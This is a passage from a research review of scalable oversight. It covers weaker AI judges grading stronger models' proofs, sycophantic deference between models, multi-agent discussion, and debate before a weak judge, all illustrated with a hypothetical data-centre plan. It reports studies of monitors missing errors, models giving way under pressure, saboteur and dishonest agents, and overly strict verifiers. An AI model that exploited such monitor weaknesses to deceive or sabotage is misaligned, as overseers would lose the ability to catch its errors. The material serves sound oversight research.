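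On hard problems, judging scores levelled off as solving ability rose. Among mathematics problems that the 15 models solved only 20–30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B succeeded on about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B on about 40%, but as judges both scored around 0.7. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one that happens to match. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in its own working.

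Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee that a model will catch a subtle error in another solution either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their scores as judges on those problems differed by about 0.1.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter a strong solver's answers. Each judge raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten percentage points, and GPT-4o, the more capable one, had little advantage. This is partly because a solver that is usually right leaves little room for improvement. But both judges also caught a smaller share of errors when the solver was strong, and the gap between their detection rates narrowed.

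### Newer models and harder proofs

Most of these judges came out in 2024 and early 2025 and did not reason at length before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two models that did, and those models' detection rates also fell as the solvers got stronger.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on work by models closer to the frontier. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. Then 29 AI judges graded the same solutions. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct, so they caught almost no errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The human graders objected, but a fairly strong open judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap in the proof.

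Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three solvers, and all three models caught its errors most easily. As a judge, it could not identify the other two models' errors. The researchers were somewhat encouraged that each model, when grading its own solutions, judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. But this is a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would get the same score as the solver.

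*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to weak reviewers. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on competition proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference came from missed errors. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while their rates of wrongly rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

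The researchers read the missed errors and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it. At other times it supplied the missing argument itself and credited the proof with it. One of their remedies uses the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. With a set of 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but a handful of 140 known errors.

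That count is generous because it includes any error that at least one of the 12 prompts caught, and some prompts also rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a more practical version that runs 12 checks and accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) similarly reports that the best cheap open judges matched leading ones on pass-or-fail grading, at 1–10% of the cost. A weaker reviewer can therefore catch some of the errors it misses with better instructions alone.

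Review by a weaker system probably works only while the reviewer can follow the mathematics. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for solutions to difficult science questions that reach the right answer by a shortcut and avoid the analysis the question was meant to test. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their ability. Checking a solution line by line is a poor substitute, because every line of a shortcut may be correct.

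Even a reviewer of about the same ability can accept a false premise. One algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) requires a proof of a false statement. Some models invented properties that made the proof work. Human graders gave these answers zero, but nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. A reviewer in a joint decision would make a similar mistake by carefully checking whether a plan achieves its stated goal without asking whether the problem it solves exists.

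AI reviewers can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check whether an AI agent has done its task. The programs rejected 79–96% of bad work but accepted only 21–70% of good work. Every model's programs were more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. A program that looks for one expected result may reject another that is just as good. Reviewers like these would stop most bad plans in the data centre, but they would also block so many good ones that the managers might soon start overruling the reviewers.

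### Giving way without an answer

A reviewer may also suspect that the proposer is wrong and approve the plan anyway. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied when language models give up their own answers under pressure. They put 200 questions to eight current models with extended reasoning switched off. A simulated user asked each question neutrally, then insisted three times on a particular answer. For questions with a known answer, the user always insisted on a wrong one.

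Some of the questions were logic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. For each puzzle, the researchers computed the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the user's answer. The models ended up adopting that answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48% when it took 12 or 16. Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle, so puzzle length cannot explain the difference.

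The researchers then separated the harder puzzle questions that a model could solve from those it could not. A question counted as solvable if the model's first answer, before any pressure, was right in at least 80% of its other conversations about that question, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. The models gave way in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable questions (3.5%) and in 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5%). So in most of the conversations where a model gave way, it had no reliable answer to abandon and followed the only party that sounded certain. People also tend to defer when they do not know the answer.

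The style of the pressure hardly mattered. Appeals to authority, other fallacies and emotional pleas were slightly less effective overall than plain repetition. This suggests that the models yielded mainly because they lacked an answer, at least when the user had no special standing.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the same conversations with reasoning set to maximum. On the harder puzzle questions, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of correct first answers rose from 69.9% to 100%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 24.4% to 98.1%. Once they could work out the answers themselves, neither model adopted the user's wrong answer in any conversation. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 19.2% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%.

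The result for Claude Sonnet 5 needs qualifying because some of its replies exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly on the largest puzzles, and the researchers excluded them. The missing puzzles may well be those on which it was most likely to give way. In the conversations it completed under both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points rather than 19.2.

### What more thinking can fix

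Pandit and colleagues also found that models judge better when they reason for longer. When they raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for grading individual steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 60 to 71. Taking the majority of as many as 16 quick verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B on each solution was hardly better than using a single quick verdict. A reviewer with a fixed amount of computing time should apparently use it for one careful reading rather than several quick ones.

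However, more reasoning does not always help. In a study of how well models verify factual claims, Davidson and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium made it more likely to accept false statements. At medium effort, the medium-sized and small versions did worse than chance at recognising falsehoods. With Gemini 3, the effects were small or mixed. Unlike the answer to a logic puzzle, a fact that a model never learned usually cannot be deduced from the information given.

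*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows that the kind of question also affects how much a reviewer's ability matters. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On trivia questions with open answers, stronger reviewers did better.

The access-control plan raises both kinds of question. With enough time, a reviewer could work out from the forty-page plan alone whether two of its steps conflict. But however long it studies the plan, it can't discover that the inventory omits some backup servers without its own access to the list of servers.

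### Measuring a system with a weaker judge

The managers cannot tell how much to trust an approval unless they know how often the reviewer catches this proposer's mistakes. To measure that, they need to know which plans were bad, and finding out requires experts and time. It would be convenient if the AI judge's verdicts could replace most of that work.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how far they can. Their question is how to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right. Suppose experts have graded a random sample of n answers, and an AI judge has graded the same sample and a great many more. The sample shows how far the judge's average is off, and the evaluators can correct for this. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the n expert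 grades are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades without a judge. The researchers show that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The judge can then do no better than double the value of the expert grades.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the judge misjudges 50, so it is right 95% of the time. At best, it flags all 50 wrong answers along with 50 correct ones. Then ρ² is about 0.47, and 100 expert grades combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 190 expert grades alone. At worst, the judge approves every answer, and its verdicts add no information.

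The theorem limits how well a weaker judge can measure a stronger system, but such a judge could still be good at vetoing bad plans. The first of these judges would make an excellent reviewer because it stops every bad plan and blocks only about one good plan in 19, while the second would be useless. The managers cannot tell them apart by overall accuracy, since both are right 95% of the time. They would have to see how each judge handles plans that experts have found to be bad, and a strong proposer produces few of those.

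A weaker judge can rank stronger systems in the wrong order. Suppose it answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the evaluators use its answers as the answer key. One model correctly answers every question the judge got right and half of the rest, so its true score is 92%. It makes the same mistakes as the judge on the remaining 8%, so it also scores 92% against the key. A perfect model disagrees with the judge on every question the judge got wrong, so it scores only 84% against the key.

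In experiments on a broad knowledge test and a chatbot comparison, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts never doubled the value of the expert grades, except when a leading model judged a very weak one. But the theorem covers only judges that are wrong at least as often as the model they assess. When judging is much easier than doing the task, a weaker system may make far fewer mistakes in judging than the stronger one makes in answering. If it makes a fifth as many, the limit rises from two to ten, so 100 expert grades could be worth as many as 1,000.

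## How models respond when a stronger model disagrees

Suppose a reviewer notices the missing backup servers and objects to the access-control plan. The proposer replies that it has considered the point and still recommends the plan. If the reviewer then drops its objection because the proposer is the stronger system, the flaw goes uncorrected even though the reviewer noticed it.

Researchers usually test for deference by having models answer a question separately, showing them each other's answers and asking again. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, weaker models defer most of the time. In another, small models overturn the judgments of large ones. In a third, teams negotiate with a member identified as the expert rather than defer to it.

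### Job titles and bare ratings

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) reports the result that looks most like deference to ability. Two models each read a film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received information about its partner, along with both ratings, and could revise its own. Any move of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating counted as deference. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others combined it with the older, less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. In some conditions, one model was told it was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other that it was a "junior trainee". Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

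| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies | Equal rank | 43% | 44% |
| Stronger, then weaker | Stronger senior, weaker junior | 37% | 78% |
| Stronger, then weaker | Stronger junior, weaker senior | 77% | 74% |
| Stronger, then weaker | Equal rank | 76% | 78% |
| Stronger, then weaker | None | 76% | 75% |

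When the models were identical, rank labels alone produced a 35-percentage-point gap in deference. When one model was weaker, it deferred in 74–78% of trials regardless of its rank, and Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh status. On this account, a weaker model has good reason to doubt its own answer when a more capable model disagrees.

The stronger model's results make this explanation hard to accept. Unless it had the senior label, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one about as often as the weaker one deferred to it. The models also exchanged only numbers, so in the last row GPT-3.5-turbo had almost no way to tell that its partner was more capable. A more mundane explanation is that copies of one model often give the same rating, so neither can move towards the other, while two different models usually disagree at least slightly. Pairing different models would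 therefore raise both deference rates, which is what happened.

The evidence that rank affects deference is stronger. When the models were unequal, labelling the stronger one senior cut its deference from 76% to 37%, but labelling the weaker one junior did not change how often it deferred. Telling the data centre's proposer that it is in charge might therefore make it less willing to accept a correct objection.

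The wording of the labels also mattered. In a pilot study, labels that gave credentials and described expertise produced a gap of only six points, which could be due to chance. The final labels specified whose judgment should carry more weight, so the models may simply have been following an instruction.

Rank has a smaller effect when models talk at length. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models in paired roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, with one trying to change the other's mind. Persuaders succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often in the higher-ranking role. The difference was 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6 for the 70B version and 2.5 for GPT-5, whose success rate rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. Models also complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 points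 more often when the requester outranked them.

A claim of expertise may be more effective than a job title. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the bare statement "a subject expert chose X" unsettles far more answers than "most people chose X". It adds that such studies change the whole sentence along with the credential, so the phrasing may explain part of the difference.

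A label that only names another model as the author seems to have little effect on recent models. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that models rated a text only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when they believed it was their own. In a matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label.

### When models exchange reasons

A proposer would send its reviewers an argument as well as a verdict. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, studied this with seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified statements as positive or negative and claims as sarcastic or literal, and answered yes-or-no commonsense questions. One model, the listener, gave its own answer and explanation. It then read another model, the speaker, argue for the opposite answer,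 and decided again.

The researchers ran each round ten times per item to see how far the listener's probabilities moved. The *influence* on an item is

P(speaker's answer after the exchange) − P(speaker's answer before it).

If the listener never gave the speaker's answer on its own but gives it in six out of ten runs afterwards, the influence is 0.6. For listeners that already leaned towards the speaker's answer, the researchers rescaled the score so that 1 still means a complete conversion. They separately scored backfires, in which the listener moved further away from the speaker.

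Most influence scores were above 0.5, so a single opposing message often changed the listener's answer. But size did not reliably predict which model would persuade the other. Large models were more persuasive on average, mainly because they were good at persuading copies of themselves. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, while the small Qwen model did poorly against the large one. Messages from small models also backfired more strongly, perhaps because a poor argument made the listener more confident in its own answer.

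Which model was listening mattered more than which was speaking. When the researchers averaged the influence each model exerted and received, susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Gemma-27B was easily persuaded on all three tasks, with average susceptibility scores of 0.78 to 0.89. On the sarcasm task, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.28 as a listener, although it was highly persuasive as a speaker.

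Across models and tasks, models that answered more consistently tended to be more easily swayed. Gemma-27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm items, but abandoned most of those labels after one message. One likely reason is that consistency on the sarcasm task often reflected a default. Qwen-7B put 98% of the items in the same category every time, although the true labels were split about evenly. The managers therefore could not identify a firm reviewer by asking it the same question ten times and checking whether its answer changed.

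Further tests on the sarcasm task changed what the listener could see. Normally, Llama-70B had little influence on Qwen-72B, with a score of 0.13. When the researchers removed Qwen-72B's own earlier answer and explanation from its instructions, the score rose to 0.76. When they removed only the explanations and kept both models' answers, it was 0.53. Llama-70B, by contrast, was about equally easy to influence with or without its earlier answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites a similar result, in which hiding a model's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. So besides recording its assessment first, as Törnberg recommends, a reviewer should be able to see its own verdict and reasons when it reads the proposer's reply.

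The researchers also swapped the explanations of Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, so that each model read the other's argument as its own and vice versa. Llama-70B became harder to persuade, and GPT-OSS-20B became easier to persuade. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning whichever model it was attributed to, so in this pair the content of the argument mattered more than its supposed author.

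Yielding was sometimes right. Exchanges between models mostly improved accuracy on the harder tasks, especially sarcasm, but generally reduced it on the easy task of judging sentiment. Small models gained more from listening to large ones than large models did from listening to small ones.

### Hiding whose answer is whose

Who made an argument can matter a great deal when the two arguments are about equally good. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with groups of copies of the same model. When two copies disagreed, the study measured *conformity*, the rate at which a model switched to its peer's answer, and *obstinacy*, the rate at which it repeated its own. The copies are equally able, so on average a model has no reason to prefer its peer's answer. Yet on questions from professional medicine, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time and kept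 its own only 19% of the time.

To separate belief from bias, the researchers describe a model as holding a certain amount of support for each answer. Reading its own earlier answer adds a weight w(own) to that answer's support, and reading the peer's adds w(peer) to the other's. The model then chooses each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. If a(own) and a(peer) are the levels of support before the exchange, conformity minus obstinacy is

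[a(peer) − a(own) + w(peer) − w(own)] / total support.

Suppose a model starts with 5 units of support for its own answer and 3 for its peer's. If each answer it reads adds one unit, the totals are 6 and 4, and it keeps its own answer with probability 6/10. If the peer's answer instead adds four units because it comes from a peer, the totals are 6 and 7, and the model switches with probability 7/13, even though its own answer started with more support.

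The remedy is to remove the labels that tell a model which answer is its own, so that it has no basis for weighting the two answers differently. Without the labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched answers 51% of the time. The labels had pushed models towards their peer's answer in 18 of the 20 pairings of five models with four question sets. The exceptions included Mistral-7B, which tended to keep its own answers to school mathematics problems even when they were wrong.

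On the medical questions, hiding the labels also cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 64%, but cut its rate of switching from wrong to right by only 15%.

This result is probably consistent with the swapped explanations, where content mattered more than authorship. Copies of one model write explanations of similar quality, so a label can easily change the decision. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations were probably enough better than Llama-70B's to outweigh the label.

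In the data centre, the reviewer knows who wrote the plan. To hide authorship, the managers could give the objection and the reply, both unsigned, to a fresh copy of the reviewer and ask which is right. But a reviewer that doesn't know who wrote what also can't use the proposer's record when that record is good evidence.

### Teams that bargain with their expert

In longer discussions, models can give the expert too little weight. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four models four rounds to talk and then took a majority vote. In one exercise, borrowed from research on human teams, the models ranked 15 items by how much they would help astronauts survive after a crash landing on the Moon. One member of the team had NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking contained 79% more error than the expert's own when the others did not know who the expert was, and 82% more when the researchers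 told them. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts show how teams wasted this knowledge. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater deserved a low rank because the crew was on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another member called these valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three exercises, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more the other members replaced their own view with the expert's, as they should on the preemption view. Teams of eight fell further short of their expert than teams of two or four.

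The models in these exercises were small. For a second set of tests, the researchers formed teams from a wider range that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 problems from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
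| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper reports that teams (first column) fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that always follows a member with the right answer (last column). Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored at most two points lower than their best single model, except on MATH-500, where they scored more than ten points lower.

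Teams that were told which model was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose the expert separately for each problem, based on which models got that problem right, so naming the expert also gave teams information about the correct answer. With only 100 problems per benchmark, the smaller margins could also be due to chance.

The habit of compromise had the advantage of limiting the harm from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result hardly suffered. They suggest that discussion diluted the saboteur's view just as it had diluted the expert's. But no one in this test had special knowledge, and the saboteur had no reputation for being right, whereas a dishonest proposer probably would have one.

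Reviewers can also compromise more easily on a ranking than on a vote about a plan. In a vote, a reviewer might approve the access-control plan in return for an extra day of testing, but the extra day would not reveal problems on servers that the tests leave out.

The order in which models speak also affects whose answer the group chooses. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The models took turns speaking for four rounds and then voted. When the two sides had started with different answers and the group chose one of them, the stronger model's answer won 80% of the time if it spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Speaking last reduced its influence less when the gap in ability was wide.

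The stronger models could have won these disagreements without any deference from the weaker ones. Alone, the stronger models answered 62% of the questions correctly and the weaker ones 41%, so the stronger side should usually have had the better argument. The groups scored 69% when the stronger model went first and 66% when it went last, both better than the stronger model alone.

Some resistance from the weaker models was useful. Xu and colleagues found that when the stronger model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable raised the group's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1%. When they also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model won more disagreements, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. Letting reviewers speak before the proposer would increase their influence but reduce average accuracy somewhat, much as a veto does.

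Reviewers have to voice their doubts for any of this to work. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a discussion in which agents sometimes keep a disagreement to themselves and may come to believe what they have said aloud. If a is the rate at which they adopt their own stated answers and γ is the net rate at which they correct themselves towards the truth, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only while agents withhold dissent at a rate below

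γ / (γ + a).

The limit is one half if agents come to believe their own statements as readily as they correct themselves, and one quarter if they come to believe them three times as readily. In experiments with language models, discussion also helped less as agents withheld more dissent.

### Groups of roughly equal models

Results from discussion are more encouraging when no model is much more capable than the others. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested three small models of comparable ability from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, judged submissions to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. Each model first answered alone, and then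 the three exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three original answers. On the jar task, discussion also worked better than just seeing the others' estimates. In the two tasks where the researchers tested groups of three copies of one model, discussion didn't help, apparently because models can correct each other only when their errors differ.

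The sabotage task is the closest to the data centre, because weaker systems were checking a stronger agent. It used 25 records with sabotage and 25 without. Discussion improved the group's suspicion score in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases, and no harmless record had an average suspicion rating above 2.8 out of 10. The agent did not take part in the discussion, so the monitors never had to resist its arguments.

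The best single model beat the group's agreed answer in three of the four tasks, but the best model varied by task. Gemini was best at the jar and football tasks, while Claude was best at judging papers. Gemini was the least accurate of the three at finding sabotage, so a company that chose a reviewer based on its jar estimates would have picked the wrong model for that task.

### Why the results conflict

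The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things as deference. If a model moves its rating from 0.70 to 0.72 because its partner said 0.90, it has deferred by Barkett's definition, but Pappu and colleagues would call this a compromise. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as a high rate of deference or as a team's refusal to defer.

The age of the models explains some of the remaining differences. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when Barkett tested it, and the effect of rank was generally smaller in the larger models that Vijjini and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues found that two current models stopped giving way on logic puzzles once they could reason long enough to solve them. But age and size can't explain all the differences, because Gemma-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both came out in 2025 and are similar in size, yet one was among the easiest models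 to sway and the other among the hardest.

Size is also a poor measure of ability. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested each model on the problems that the groups later discussed. On difficult mathematics problems, Llama-70B got 44% right and Qwen-7B, a tenth of its size, got 59%. Some of the small models that larger models did not dominate in the influence experiments may therefore have been at least as good at the task.

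Because they had measured ability directly, the researchers could test whether a model is influenced more by a stronger peer. Two copies of one model discussed each problem with a third, different model. *Reception* is how often a copy switched from a wrong initial answer to the right one when the third model had started with the right one. Qwen-7B's reception was 62% with Gemma-12B, which was 9 points more accurate than Qwen-7B, and 60% with GPT-OSS-120B, which was more than 21 points more accurate. Yet after one exchange, Qwen-7B was 8 points more accurate with Gemma-12B and 17 points more accurate with GPT-OSS-120B than when it talked only to copies of itself.

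So Qwen-7B gained more from the stronger partner because that partner had more right answers to offer, not because Qwen-7B adopted them more readily. Nilayam and colleagues found that, across nine combinations of models and tasks, the gain was roughly proportional to the partner's advantage multiplied by the listener's reception. Part of this fit follows from the definitions, as they acknowledge, but a rate measured with one partner also predicted the gain from the other fairly well. Models can also adopt right answers from a weaker partner. On questions that require combining several facts, Gemma-12B adopted 62.5% of the right answers that the weaker Qwen-7B offered when Gemma-12B's own answer was wrong, but it lost nearly as much by abandoning right answers of its own.

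These results suggest that the models did not recognise superior ability and defer to it. The type of task seems to matter more. A model can often check a mathematical argument after reading it, but a short, possibly sarcastic remark gives it little to check. *Position Matters More Than Channel* describes earlier experiments in which models rarely followed wrong peers on facts they knew, but almost always followed them on questions nobody could answer. Difficulty does not fully explain deference, since Gemma-27B deferred even on the easy sentiment task.

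The number of rounds matters too. When Nilayam and colleagues told the third model to defend a wrong answer, Qwen-7B gave up right answers in the first round in only 2.6% of cases with Gemma-12B and 6.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma-12B often failed to stick to the wrong answer, so the difference may not be due to ability. By the fourth round, a dishonest GPT-OSS-120B had left Qwen-7B about 6 points less accurate than if it had talked only to copies of itself, while an honest one had made it 21 points more accurate. Even a weaker opponent did little damage at first but had lowered its listeners' accuracy by 4.5 points by the fourth round. Single-round experiments can therefore understate both the benefit and the danger of a long discussion.

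A joint decision depends less on how often a reviewer gives way than on whether the objections it drops are mistaken. Suppose 10% of plans are bad, and a reviewer initially rejects 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. If it drops 60% of its mistaken objections after hearing the proposer but only 6% of its sound ones, roughly as Qwen-7B did in mathematics, it ends up rejecting 75% of bad plans and 4% of good ones. About 2.8% of the plans it approves are then bad, compared with 2.4% before the discussion, but it blocks far fewer good plans. If it instead drops 76% of both its sound and its mistaken objections, it rejects only 19% of bad plans, and 8.4% of the plans it approves are bad.

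## Debate between strong systems before a weaker judge

The managers could also bring in a second system about as capable as the proposer and reward it for finding fault with the access-control plan. Suppose this critic objects that the inventory omits some backup servers. The proposer replies that those servers are switched off. The critic answers that someone logged in to one of them last night, and quotes a line from the log. A weaker reviewer might never have noticed the omission, but it can check the log for that line.

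In a *debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, usually weaker than both, decides. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer before the judge.

### How a debate narrows the question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work people cannot judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each agent does best by telling the truth, because a false statement gives its opponent an easy way to win.

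A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. The case for a plan may contain thousands of claims, but the two systems argue only about the one the opponent thinks is false. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score once two strong players finish the game.

To make the idea precise, they treat the judge as a fast procedure H that answers yes or no to a question q. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a judge can settle depend on who helps it:

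| Procedure | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge works alone | H(q) is true | P (easy to solve) |
| One system offers evidence x | some x makes H(q, x) true | NP (easy to check) |
| A second system replies with y | some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P |
| The two alternate, with more turns for longer questions | the same pattern continues | PSPACE |

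PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The proposer states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and after 40 rounds the two disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test that one number.

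This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge judges the last small step correctly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say experiments must show whether real debates work. They worry that people may reject a true statement because it contradicts what they already believe, or lose track of an argument that uses unfamiliar concepts. The judge also needs some access to the facts. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge can never see the coin.

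Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar both saw the whole picture, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, which then chose correctly 88.9% of the time. When the liar could change its answer instead of committing to one digit at the start, the judge was correct only 74.4% of the time.

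### Early tests with language models

Debate between language models first showed encouraging results when the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Weaker judges answered more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy further. Much of the benefit may have come from debaters finding the relevant evidence, since debate helps less when the judge can also read the passage.

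Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On these tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a judge that answered alone. It did better than consultancy, but that comparison can make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the consultant in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that trusted it would do no better than chance.

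### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, set up a fairer comparison between debate and consultancy. In debate, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic running on the same model says whether it agrees and argues for its view. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In both, a weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

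The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had independently checked the solution.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Score with debate, compared with consultancy | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
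| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

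Debate clearly helped the first three judges. The last two differences could easily be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate on the programming problems, so the benefit came from criticism rather than from more text.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still gained a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B was close to its stronger partner in problem-solving ability and gained almost nothing.

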